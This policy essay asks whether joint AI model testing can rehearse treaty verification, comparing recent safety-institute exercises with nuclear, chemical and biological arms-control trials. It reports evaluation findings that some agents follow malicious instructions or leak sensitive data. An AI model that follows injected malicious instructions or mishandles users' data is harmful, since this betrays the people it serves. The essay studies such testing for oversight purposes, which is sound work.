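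The lawsuit doesn't seem to threaten safety testing directly, because the alleged agreement concerns the pace of development, and a company can test a rival's model without agreeing to slow anything down. But the two subjects are closely related. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that Amodei also called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, and that the three companies had already been discussing a standards body.

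The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to do with the results. If each tests the other's model and then makes its own decision about release, they compete much as before. If they promise in advance to hold back any model that fails, they have agreed to limit what they sell. Such a promise is much closer to a red line and would be the better rehearsal for one, but it may also carry the most legal risk.

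OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. An exemption for sharing information might not cover a full programme of testing, and this one treats Chinese companies as a threat.

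The lawsuit came after the companies' talks, so it is unlikely to have caused the 2026 deal to fail. Broader antitrust concerns could have contributed, but no public evidence shows that they did.

### Government institutes

Government institutes face less risk under competition law because they don't sell AI models. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had examined before release. Neither the 2025 exchange nor the draft deal of 2026 offered access to models before release.

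The international network of institutes began with a small pilot in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up facts and its performance in several languages.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry.

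The same nine participants ran the third exercise, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The exercise tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered hacking.

For the fraud and leakage part, the institutes assembled 156 tasks and translated them from English into eight other languages. Singapore ran the main tests on two models and sent the records to the other institutes, which graded them in the languages they knew. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed between 14% and 35%. An agent that refused a harmless task also failed, so a failure did not always mean that the agent had done something dangerous.

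One institute ran all the main tests, so this part provides little evidence about whether different laboratories would get the same result. It shows how much graders can disagree about the same record. They disagreed about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others were quicker to mark cases as impossible to judge. Two AI models also graded the records. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

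Hacking tasks are easier to grade. In the usual format, called capture the flag, the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, so graders only need to check whether it found the text. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two sets of these tasks on two open models. They first ran a common baseline to make their set-ups consistent, then each varied different settings to see which ones affected the results.

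Most of the settings made little difference to the success rate. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. One model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text, each a little shorter than a word) in 81% of its failures on the harder set, yet doubling the limit barely helped. This helps treaty negotiators, who would otherwise have to argue about each of these settings, though a stronger model might make better use of a higher limit.

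The number of attempts mattered more. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a particular break-in on each attempt. A single attempt will probably fail and miss the ability, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. The imaginary treaty's clause about 100 attempts on practice networks would therefore have to specify whether that means one attempt on each of 100 networks or ten attempts on each of ten.

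Lessons carried over from one exercise to the next. After feedback from the second exercise, the organisers of the third kept the AI graders' verdicts off the human graders' main worksheet so that the humans would form their own opinions. They also used two AI graders instead of one. The hacking tests used software that the American institute had written, although the United States did not take part.

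This is evidence that joint testing builds procedures, though so far only for more joint testing. The listed participants were all public bodies, so inspectors were practising with other inspectors. Verification also involves the developer being inspected, and no developer took part as a host with secrets and a reputation to protect.

### One test in two laboratories

A smaller exercise by the Singaporean and Korean institutes provides the best evidence on whether two laboratories get the same result. They tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, such as handling refunds or preparing for a new employee's first day. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* appeared in January 2026, and the full paper, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), followed in June.

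Each institute designed six scenarios, and both ran all twelve on the same three models, ten times per model. They used the same grading criteria and the same AI grader, but each built its own testing software. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent both completed the task correctly and handled all the data safely.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
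| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five percentage points of each other, and both institutes ranked the models in the same order on each set of scenarios. The results agree more closely than one might expect from separately built software.

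The exception is model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the results differ by 23 points. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. But the runs came from six scenarios, and this was the largest of six comparisons, so the evidence of a real difference is weaker than the 1% figure suggests.

Almost all of the gap came from how often the model completed the task correctly, which it did in 35 runs in Singapore and only 21 in Korea. It handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's. If a treaty banned models that scored above 50% on some dangerous task, a gap like this could put a model over the limit in one laboratory but not the other, and the host would prefer the laboratory where its model scored lower.

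Baek and colleagues treat the differences between the two set-ups as part of the design. In Korea's version, for example, the agent had to use a special tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore's the two took turns. Such choices may matter, but the exercise did not show which one caused the gap. Inspectors with a disputed result would need to identify the cause, perhaps by swapping one component at a time between the laboratories.

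The exercise also offers some evidence that trained people take their experience from one joint test into another. Seven of the paper's eight authors had contributed to the network's third exercise, and they chose the topic because agents had struggled with sensitive data there. Whether any of them would join an AI treaty inspection is unknown, because none has taken place.

### Testing across the US-China divide

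No American developer is publicly known to have tested a Chinese developer's model by agreement, or the reverse. The two governments have not announced any joint tests either. Companies may have arranged tests privately, but these would do little to prepare anyone outside those companies.

Evaluators in the United States and China test models from the other country without an agreement. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which it downloaded and ran on its own servers. It found that agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, publishes risk assessments that cover both American and Chinese models.

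An evaluator can learn more technical information from a one-sided test than from a cross-test. An American evaluator who downloads a Chinese model can examine its internal workings, retrain it and run it as often as the budget allows. OpenAI's testers could do none of this with Claude through an API. The evaluator with the downloaded model also knows exactly which file it tested, although it can't tell whether the developer runs the same version for its own customers.

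Chinese evaluators have a harder time testing closed American models, because they only have access through an ordinary account or a middleman, and the company can cut that access off.

One-sided testing involves no negotiation. The evaluator picks the tests, decides what counts as a failure and publishes when it likes. The developer has no chance to point out wrong settings, which were a problem even in the joint testing by OpenAI and Anthropic.

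### Which steps have they practised?

The table lists six steps in a joint test and how far each exercise went with them.

| Exercise | Agreeing scope | Granting access | Running tests | Comparing results | Settling disagreement | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK tests, 2024 | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes | Yes | No public procedure | Joint reports |
| Network, first and second exercises | Yes | No host involved | Yes | Yes | Informal, between institutes | Joint reports |
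| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Partly: each chose its own tests | Yes, to released models | Yes | Roughly | Partly: OpenAI corrected its own grading | Two reports, released together |
| Network, third exercise | Yes, in detail | No host involved | Yes | Yes, between graders | Informal discussion | Joint report, models unnamed |
| Singapore and Korea, 2026 | Yes, in detail | No host involved | Yes, in both laboratories | Yes, in detail | Differences reported but not resolved | Joint paper, models unnamed |
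| OpenAI and Anthropic draft deal, 2026 | Discussed | Discussed | No | No | Unknown | No |
| One-sided US and Chinese tests | No | No | Yes | No | No | By the tester alone |

Running tests is by far the best-practised step, and settling disagreements is the least practised, largely because participants have had little to disagree about. When the Singaporean and Korean institutes got different scores, they could publish both without resolving the difference. Two governments disputing whether a model breaks a treaty would have to agree on one answer.

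Several other steps that verification would need do not appear in any of these exercises:

- **Confirming model identity.** OpenAI's testers sent requests to Claude's API and accepted that the right model was answering. Nothing in the report suggests that they tried to check.
- **Checking for undeclared models.** Every exercise began with a list of models that the participants had chosen to test.
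- **Looking for deliberate cheating.** No host had agreed to hide a violation so that the testers could try to find it.
- **Ruling on a disputed finding**, and deciding whether inspectors may publish it over the host's objection.
- **Going back** to see whether a host has fixed a problem or weakened a safeguard since the last visit.

Testers have had a little practice at protecting a host's secrets, but mainly outside these exercises, in the UK institute's confidential testing pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The companies' 2025 exchange largely avoided the problem by using models that were already on sale.

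## What did the 1988 US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment achieve?

In the Joint Verification Experiment, held in the late summer of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion and let the other side's weapons scientists measure it on site. Supporters of cross-testing cite it more often than any other precedent. It went well beyond any joint test of AI models so far, because the two governments were rivals, the hosts had secrets to protect, and a signed treaty still lacked an agreed method of verification.

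### A limit of 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with a yield (energy released) of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Under Article I, the ban began on 31 March 1976 (treaty text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

Politics shaped the 150-kiloton limit more than measurement did. One of the negotiators recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that they left the choice to the two leaders and expected a limit between 100 and 300 kilotons. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine add that seismic stations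 outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Both had a stake in that claim, since van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Paine for a group that wanted to end nuclear testing.

Both countries announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit, but neither ratified the treaty for many years. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* describes the original protocol, which required them to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of some explosions. These data would have made it much easier to judge the size of later tests. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which some American senators opposed because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

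### Why did the two sides disagree about the size of explosions?

Stations thousands of kilometres away can record the seismic waves from a large underground explosion. Seismologists average the readings into a magnitude, then work out the yield from a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site

A and B are estimated from explosions of known yield. The Americans had used their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock far below the surface weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries waves better, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same yield. The error could be large. For a 1965 test in Alaska with a yield of 80 kilotons, the Nevada formula had given 300.

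When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid missing a real violation. If the uncorrected formula doubled the apparent yield of every Soviet test, half the correction would still leave each test looking 41% too big, because the scale is logarithmic. A legal explosion of 120 kilotons would appear to be 170. From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would explain.

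American officials put the accuracy of seismic measurement at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. As van der Vink and Paine point out, a 300-kiloton test would read as 150 or less only about one time in 40, and a cheating state could not choose which tests would read low. Combining three independent types of seismic measurement would also have cut the random error from a factor of two to 1.5.

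The Reagan administration wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast it shortens. Engineers then calculate the yield from the shock wave's speed and the properties of the rock.

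The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 150-kiloton explosion could be measured at anywhere from about 115 to 195 kilotons. This figure was based on four trials in Nevada and applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in rock types the Americans knew. A one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable would change the result by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement.

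CORRTEX needs a hole drilled in advance next to a bomb that the host has announced, so it can't reveal a secret explosion, although seismic stations can. Testing a declared AI model has the same limitation, because it can't reveal a model that the host has kept secret.

### The private project of 1986

Two years before the governments' experiment, a private group put American instruments near the Soviet test site. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental organisation where Paine worked, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first-year cost at $2.4 million and said the project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that American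 scientists had installed their first instruments in Kazakhstan by mid-July.

This private project resembles two companies testing each other's models more closely than the 1988 experiment does, because the American side had no official role. It still depended on both governments. The Soviet authorities kept the Americans off the test site itself but let them choose places for their stations 200 to 300 kilometres away. When Soviet seismologists came to the United States that November to choose sites around the Nevada range, the State Department would not let them into Nevada, so they picked the sites from documents. The administration had offered them access on condition that they first watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, using the private project as leverage for its preferred method.

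The stations were working around both sites by early 1988, and the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to calibrate them. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Амрамина and Пилипенко, 2018), the fullest history, reports that three stations could detect an explosion of about 0.01 kilotons and locate it to within 3 to 5 kilometres. Waves from Semipalatinsk were more than twice as large as waves from Nevada for equal yields at equal distances, which helps explain the apparent Soviet violations.

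Specialists in both countries already knew most of this, according to participants the two historians interviewed. The project mattered more as a public demonstration. NRDC credited it with helping to persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Congress dropped the measure that autumn, before the Reykjavik summit.

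It also led to a larger, more permanent network, which van der Vink's consortium negotiated once it was clear that Moscow would accept foreign stations. About 20 stations were planned across the Soviet Union, with a similar number in the United States sending data to the Soviets. But in 1987 the White House rejected a proposal in Congress for a government agency to install 12 stations, and in June 1988 it told a House committee that comparing such stations with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose".

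### Two explosions in 1988

Official talks on verifying the treaty began in November 1987, and at the Washington summit a month later the two governments agreed to design a joint experiment. The White House said it hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

Soviet officials and scientists first visited the Nevada site in January 1988. Troy Wade, a senior official at the US Department of Energy who met them in New York, asked the head of the delegation to avoid difficult subjects at the press conference in Las Vegas. According to Wade's recollection in the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2007), the man instead announced that his side did not trust the United States and did not believe the measurements could be made.

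The next problem was a hole. CORRTEX needed a perfectly straight one parallel to the hole for the bomb, and the Soviets said they couldn't drill it. The Americans didn't believe them and told them to go ahead, and the hole came out crooked. Wade thought the experiment was finished when his side then offered to drill the hole itself, but the Soviets agreed. American military transport planes, with Soviet pilots and navigators joining them in Helsinki, carried a drill rig, pipe and even drilling mud to Kazakhstan. Wade put the bill at something like $12 million, which his department had to find in its own budget. (He also remembered the gap between the holes as thirty metres, which is three times the usual figure; he may have been thinking of feet.)

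Some of this equipment shipped before the agreement was signed. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show crews loading a plane on 15 April, six weeks before the two foreign ministers signed it in Moscow. Another 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment followed in July.

Each side worried about what the visitors might learn. With some ingenuity, the instruments that measure a bomb's yield can also record the timing of events inside it, which gives clues to its design. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, calls the effort to allow the yield measurement but not the timing measurement "a great intellectual game" in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker’s Interview*. Both delegations included intelligence officers, according to Wade.

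The negotiators had a precedent for some of their safeguards in a companion treaty of 1976, which covered nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation and had an elaborate inspection protocol. Wade recalls that the visiting side would have sent two complete sets of equipment, and the host could take both apart and choose which one the visitors used. Nobody ever carried out an inspection under that protocol, but he saw it as the origin of the 1988 experiment.

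The first explosion, of an American bomb, took place in Nevada on 17 August, and teams from both countries measured it on site. The CORRTEX readings were 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. Readings from distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140, and the Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the method Washington called unreliable had cleared the United States of a violation. The American negotiator said the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. He was probably right, since a CORRTEX reading of 163 is consistent with a true yield as low as about 125. But American officials had for years treated readings above 150 kilotons from Soviet tests as likely violations.

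The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Soviet bomb and the American cables and instruments were in the hole that the Americans had drilled. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, Sykes and Ekstrom later calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, very close to the on-site measurements. Their estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at the 68% level, or roughly 1.6 at the 95% level, which is better than the official factor of two but worse than the 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX.

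On the day of the second explosion, the White House said that CORRTEX was effective and unintrusive and that Moscow should now be able to accept it (Reagan Library, 1988). The US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion, although Soviet officials had reportedly agreed to publish it. Outside scientists therefore had to judge the comparison without some of the data.

### What went into the 1990 protocol?

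Negotiators in Geneva finished a new verification protocol in June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, it let the other side measure the explosion with a cable in a nearby hole, as in 1988, and with seismic monitoring. For tests above 35 kilotons, it allowed on-site inspection. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, a visiting country could use three seismic stations from the host's national network. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990.

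The experiment is evidence that a jointly tested procedure can carry over into a treaty, and such evidence is missing for AI. The two sides tried out a procedure together, and less than two years later their negotiators had written it into the treaty's new protocol. Some of the same people were involved in both the experiment and the negotiations. Viktor Mikhailov led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and then served as scientific leader of the Soviet delegation in Geneva, where the American side included experts from the US weapons laboratories.

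The experiment took nine months from the Washington summit to the second explosion. Even after this rehearsal, the protocol took another 21 months. The two sides spent part of that time working out how to protect secrets, including, Hecker says, what size the canister around the bomb had to be to stop visitors learning its design.

American inspectors never got to use the protocol on a Soviet explosion. The last Soviet test was on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect. The United States carried out more than a dozen further tests over roughly the next two years, so only American tests were left to measure. In Hecker's view, the end of the Cold War had by then made the treaty irrelevant.

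### Would politics have produced the treaty anyway?

In the usual account, given by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the experiment's success led to ratification. Hecker (2017) likewise writes that the two explosions enabled the new protocol. This account fits the order of events. It also fits the White House's stated aim before the experiment of getting the Soviets to accept CORRTEX, which they then did.

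The experiment, or the data exchanged around it, may also have changed an official US judgement. In June 1988 the head of the US arms control agency testified that Soviet violations were likely. In its February 1990 report, the government said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. Between the two statements, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion on site and received the yields of five earlier ones, which they needed to correct their formula. But a new president had also taken office, so the softer wording may have had a political cause.

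Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was never the main obstacle. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty, because any Soviet programme of repeated cheating would show up and a single undetected breach would bring little military benefit. The Reagan administration could measure Soviet tests at least as well, yet called the treaty unverifiable. Van der Vink and Paine say it wanted to keep testing, and that a long argument over how to measure large explosions delayed talks on banning all nuclear tests. They quote a Pentagon official who wrote, shortly after leaving office in 1988, that some colleagues saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues for this reason.

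In their account, the experiment looks like the solution to a problem that Washington had partly created. It may still have been necessary. Once the administration made CORRTEX its condition for ratifying, the Soviets had to decide whether they could accept foreign cables next to their bombs, and a trial was a sensible way to find out.

Soviet politics had also shifted before the trial, so the government might have accepted CORRTEX without a rehearsal. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet testing for 19 months from August 1985, let in the NRDC seismologists, and agreed to on-site measurements before anyone knew the results. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that after the moratorium failed to win over Washington, Soviet policy on testing was essentially to avoid offending the Americans while larger agreements on missiles and conventional forces were within reach.

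The experiment probably influenced how the two countries would verify the treaty more than whether they would ratify it. It may also have sped up ratification, though nobody can say by how much. Without the experiment, the two countries might have settled for exchanging calibration data and relying on seismic stations, if Washington had been willing to drop its demand for CORRTEX.

The experiment also had advantages that an American and a Chinese AI company would lack today. The treaty was already 14 years old, both countries said they were obeying it, and the scientists knew which quantity to measure and what the limit was. Both governments paid for the work and wanted it to succeed. The United States and China have not yet agreed on a red line for AI models, so company testers would have to guess what a later treaty might require them to measure.

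The NRDC project had less official support, and its influence is harder to trace. Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with getting the negotiations moving again, though both have ties to the institute that ran the Soviet half of the project. It showed that Moscow would admit foreign instruments, and the 1990 protocol gave a role to seismic stations inside the host country. But the US administration kept dismissing such stations for two years after the first ones were running. The project seems to have persuaded receptive members of Congress but to have had little effect on the officials who controlled the negotiations.

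### The contacts that outlasted the treaty

Several participants thought the personal contacts mattered more than the measurements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Mikhailov as saying that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Such praise is weak evidence by itself, but according to the center's *Science Collaboration*, contacts from the experiment and the Geneva talks led to the first visits by American weapons scientists to the closed Soviet nuclear cities, in 1990 and 1991. Wade believed that working together after the Soviet collapse would otherwise have been much harder.

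The scientists knew each other, but they still needed their governments' permission to visit. Hecker heard in 1990 that the Soviet laboratories wanted him to come, and he repeatedly asked the Department of Energy to let him go. Officials there feared that the scientists would act ahead of political decisions, and the laboratory directors did not exchange visits until February 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

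Official interest in the experiment later faded. Both governments sent delegations to Nevada for its 25th anniversary in 2013. Neither marked the 30th in 2018, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, but veterans at the Russian laboratory in Snezhinsk wrote to Hecker to congratulate him.

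## Did other rehearsals lead to working verification?

People often cite the 1988 experiment partly because it ended well. Exercises that led to no treaty get much less attention, so looking only at the rehearsals behind famous treaties would turn up mostly successes. A fairer approach is to start from the rehearsals and ask what followed. Since the 1970s governments have practised checking a complete ban on nuclear tests, a ban on chemical weapons, a stronger ban on biological weapons, and the dismantling of nuclear warheads. The work on nuclear tests and chemical weapons led to verification systems that operate today, but the work on biological weapons and warheads has not.

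### Seismic trials for a nuclear test ban

In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for detecting underground nuclear explosions. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the idea to two young Swedish researchers who left a 1973 meeting convinced that occasional gatherings of experts would produce nothing concrete. The group met for the next twenty years. The conference did not start negotiating the test ban treaty until 1994.

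In the group's design, each country's seismic stations send readings to an international data centre. The centre matches readings from different stations to work out the time and place of each seismic event, then sends every government a list of these events. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe three full-scale trials of this design in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Trial | Dates | Participation | What stations sent | Data centres |
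|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Basic readings, such as a wave's arrival time | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington |
| Second | April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Basic readings and full recordings | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra |
| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 133 stations and 60 countries by the end | Continuous data from the main stations, recordings on request from the rest | Arlington only |

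The second trial exposed many problems, which the group listed in a preliminary report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Stations reported about 65,000 signals over 42 days. Roughly 20% arrived after the deadline, and more than half of all the signals could not be matched to any event. The final lists usually came out a day or two late, and a few were at least fifteen days late. The four centres also disagreed with each other, and only about 40% of the events in the final lists had been found by all of them.

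The seismologists concluded that the real system should have a single data centre. The Singaporean and Korean AI institutes had a similar problem when their laboratories scored the same model differently, but the seismologists' solution may be hard to copy. Every member of the test ban treaty can get the raw data and redo the centre's analysis, which probably makes a single centre easier to accept. AI developers would be much less willing to share their raw material with everyone.

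The third trial's centre, in Arlington, Virginia, had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year, which the United States paid. Much of the trial carried over into the treaty's verification system. The United States gave the software to the treaty organisation in Vienna, and negotiators drew the list of 50 main seismic stations largely from the trial. Bernt Hokland, a Norwegian analyst who had spent eight months at the Arlington centre, later worked for seven years as a lead analyst in Vienna. Console says many members of the expert group joined the new organisation's staff or its verification working group. Console and Ringdal both belonged to the group from its first year, so they had reason to think well of it, but the reuse of the software and stations is solid evidence that the trial contributed to the treaty's system.

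The trials left out the hardest judgement, which is whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. Most of the events were earthquakes, quarry blasts and the like, and by 1991 the group had not yet addressed how to tell them apart, though it described this in its report as crucial for governments. The treaty also leaves the judgement to governments, which decide whether an event detected by the data centre was a nuclear test.

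Other methods entered the treaty without a rehearsal. Negotiators included 80 stations to detect radioactive particles, 60 to detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 11 to detect sound in the oceans, although countries had little shared experience of using these methods to detect nuclear tests. They left out satellites and electromagnetic pulse detectors, which had not had broad international trials either, but a dedicated satellite system was also very expensive.

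The United Nations adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It can't enter into force until 44 particular countries ratify it, and in November 2021 eight of them still had not. The network operates anyway, and by then 303 of its 337 facilities had passed certification and it had detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. So the rehearsals helped to build a very good detection network, but members still had no right to on-site inspections, which the treaty allows only once it is in force.

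### Trial inspections at chemical plants

A chemical plant resembles an AI company more than a seismic station does, because a private firm usually owns it and has trade secrets to protect. By the late 1980s, negotiators in Geneva were revising a draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention and needed to know whether inspectors visiting a factory could tell that it was not making chemicals for weapons.

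*Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reports that by March 1989 six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had held mock inspections at their own plants. In the three-day American inspection, officials from the US arms control agency visited a plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, whose Dutch-owned operator, Akzo, had volunteered. The plant made chemicals that a weapons programme could also use, so the proposed ban would have subjected it to regular inspection. The mock inspections were meant to test techniques and to get companies used to having official inspectors on site.

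At that stage the inspectors and the host came from the same country, which made the exercise much easier. Visits by a rival soon followed. *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991) reports that Soviet delegations visited seven American sites within twelve months. Most were weapons sites, but two were commercial plants, one owned by Akzo and one by DuPont. These visits are a fairly close parallel to a Chinese team visiting an American AI developer, except that the two governments arranged them and the Soviet visitors did not work for a competing company.

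Ross and colleagues, who worked for a contractor to the US arms control agency, also analysed more than 40 trial inspections by various countries to estimate how many people the future inspectorate would need and what it would cost, and to work out how to organise it. Joint tests of AI models could supply similar figures, such as how many days a team needs for each model, even if the tests soon went out of date.

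Britain practised challenge inspections, which a country can demand when it suspects another of cheating. It began with government sites. The aim, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament, was to show compliance while protecting national security, "particularly at sensitive sites". By June 1991, Britain had gone on to hold two joint exercises with Germany and a series at civil chemical plants, according to a list of British papers in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

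The finished convention has detailed rules on managed access for challenge inspections. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty, and ask inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to inspect. These rules address the same problem that the British exercises explored. That suggests the exercises shaped them, though the negotiators might have arrived at similar rules by argument alone.

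The trials did not settle the political disputes. The United States had proposed an unlimited right to demand challenge inspections, but China, India and Brazil considered this too intrusive. West Germany suggested spot checks on all chemical works, which diplomats thought could mean several thousand inspections a year. Britain wanted to limit the number of challenge inspections and keep the accusing country off the inspection team, partly to reduce industrial espionage. Greco (1991) reports in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that by late 1991, when more than 40 trials had taken place, American officials were themselves leaning towards a limited right to refuse inspections because they worried about leaks from sensitive sites. Practice may help a host manage such worries, but it could also make the host more aware of what it stands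 to lose.

The companies had reasons to cooperate that had little to do with the trials. *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, notes that the chemical industry had taken part in the negotiations since 1986. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran had put governments under pressure to agree a ban, and Western industry associations supported one in principle but insisted on protection for their secrets. Chemical companies in many industrialised countries were also used to official health and environmental checks, whereas AI developers have much less experience of being inspected.

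The convention entered into force in April 1997, and its inspectors have routinely visited chemical plants since. No member asked for a challenge inspection in the first 25 years, so the rules Britain had carefully rehearsed had still not been tested on a country that another had formally accused.

### Trial visits for the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would add one, according to a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. Under the protocol, inspectors would make random visits to facilities that countries had declared, and follow up if something in a declaration looked odd. If doubts remained, a country could call for a challenge investigation.

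Several governments tried out such visits. Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant during the preparatory talks, and Britain and Brazil made a joint practice visit in 1996. Like the chemical trials, these were held at real facilities, and the later ones took place during a real negotiation.

American drug and biotechnology companies were not persuaded. Their trade association had already set out its concerns when *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation* (Woollett, 1998) discussed them. Seachrist, in the trade publication BioWorld, quoted an anonymous industry source who complained that "we haven't been given a model of how these inspections will help". The source wanted a regime that was cost-effective and caught violators. This was reasonable, because a trial can show that inspectors are courteous and leave without secrets but still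 not show that they would catch a violator.

The companies also feared theft. A US bill of November 1999, quoted in the article *Biological Weapons Convention* (2016), stated that a single strain of bacteria could represent a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. Unlike a chemical plant, a strain can be carried off by an inspector, because a few cells are enough to grow a new culture. AI companies have a similar problem, because a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Four years into the negotiations, the bill called for a series of trial visits at industry sites, both during the talks and after them.

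Pearson, Dando and Sims record that the negotiators met for their 24th session on 23 July 2001 to consider a compromise text from the chairman. The United States rejected the text two days later. American officials said that the protocol would do little to expose cheating and would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk. Negotiations on that text never resumed.

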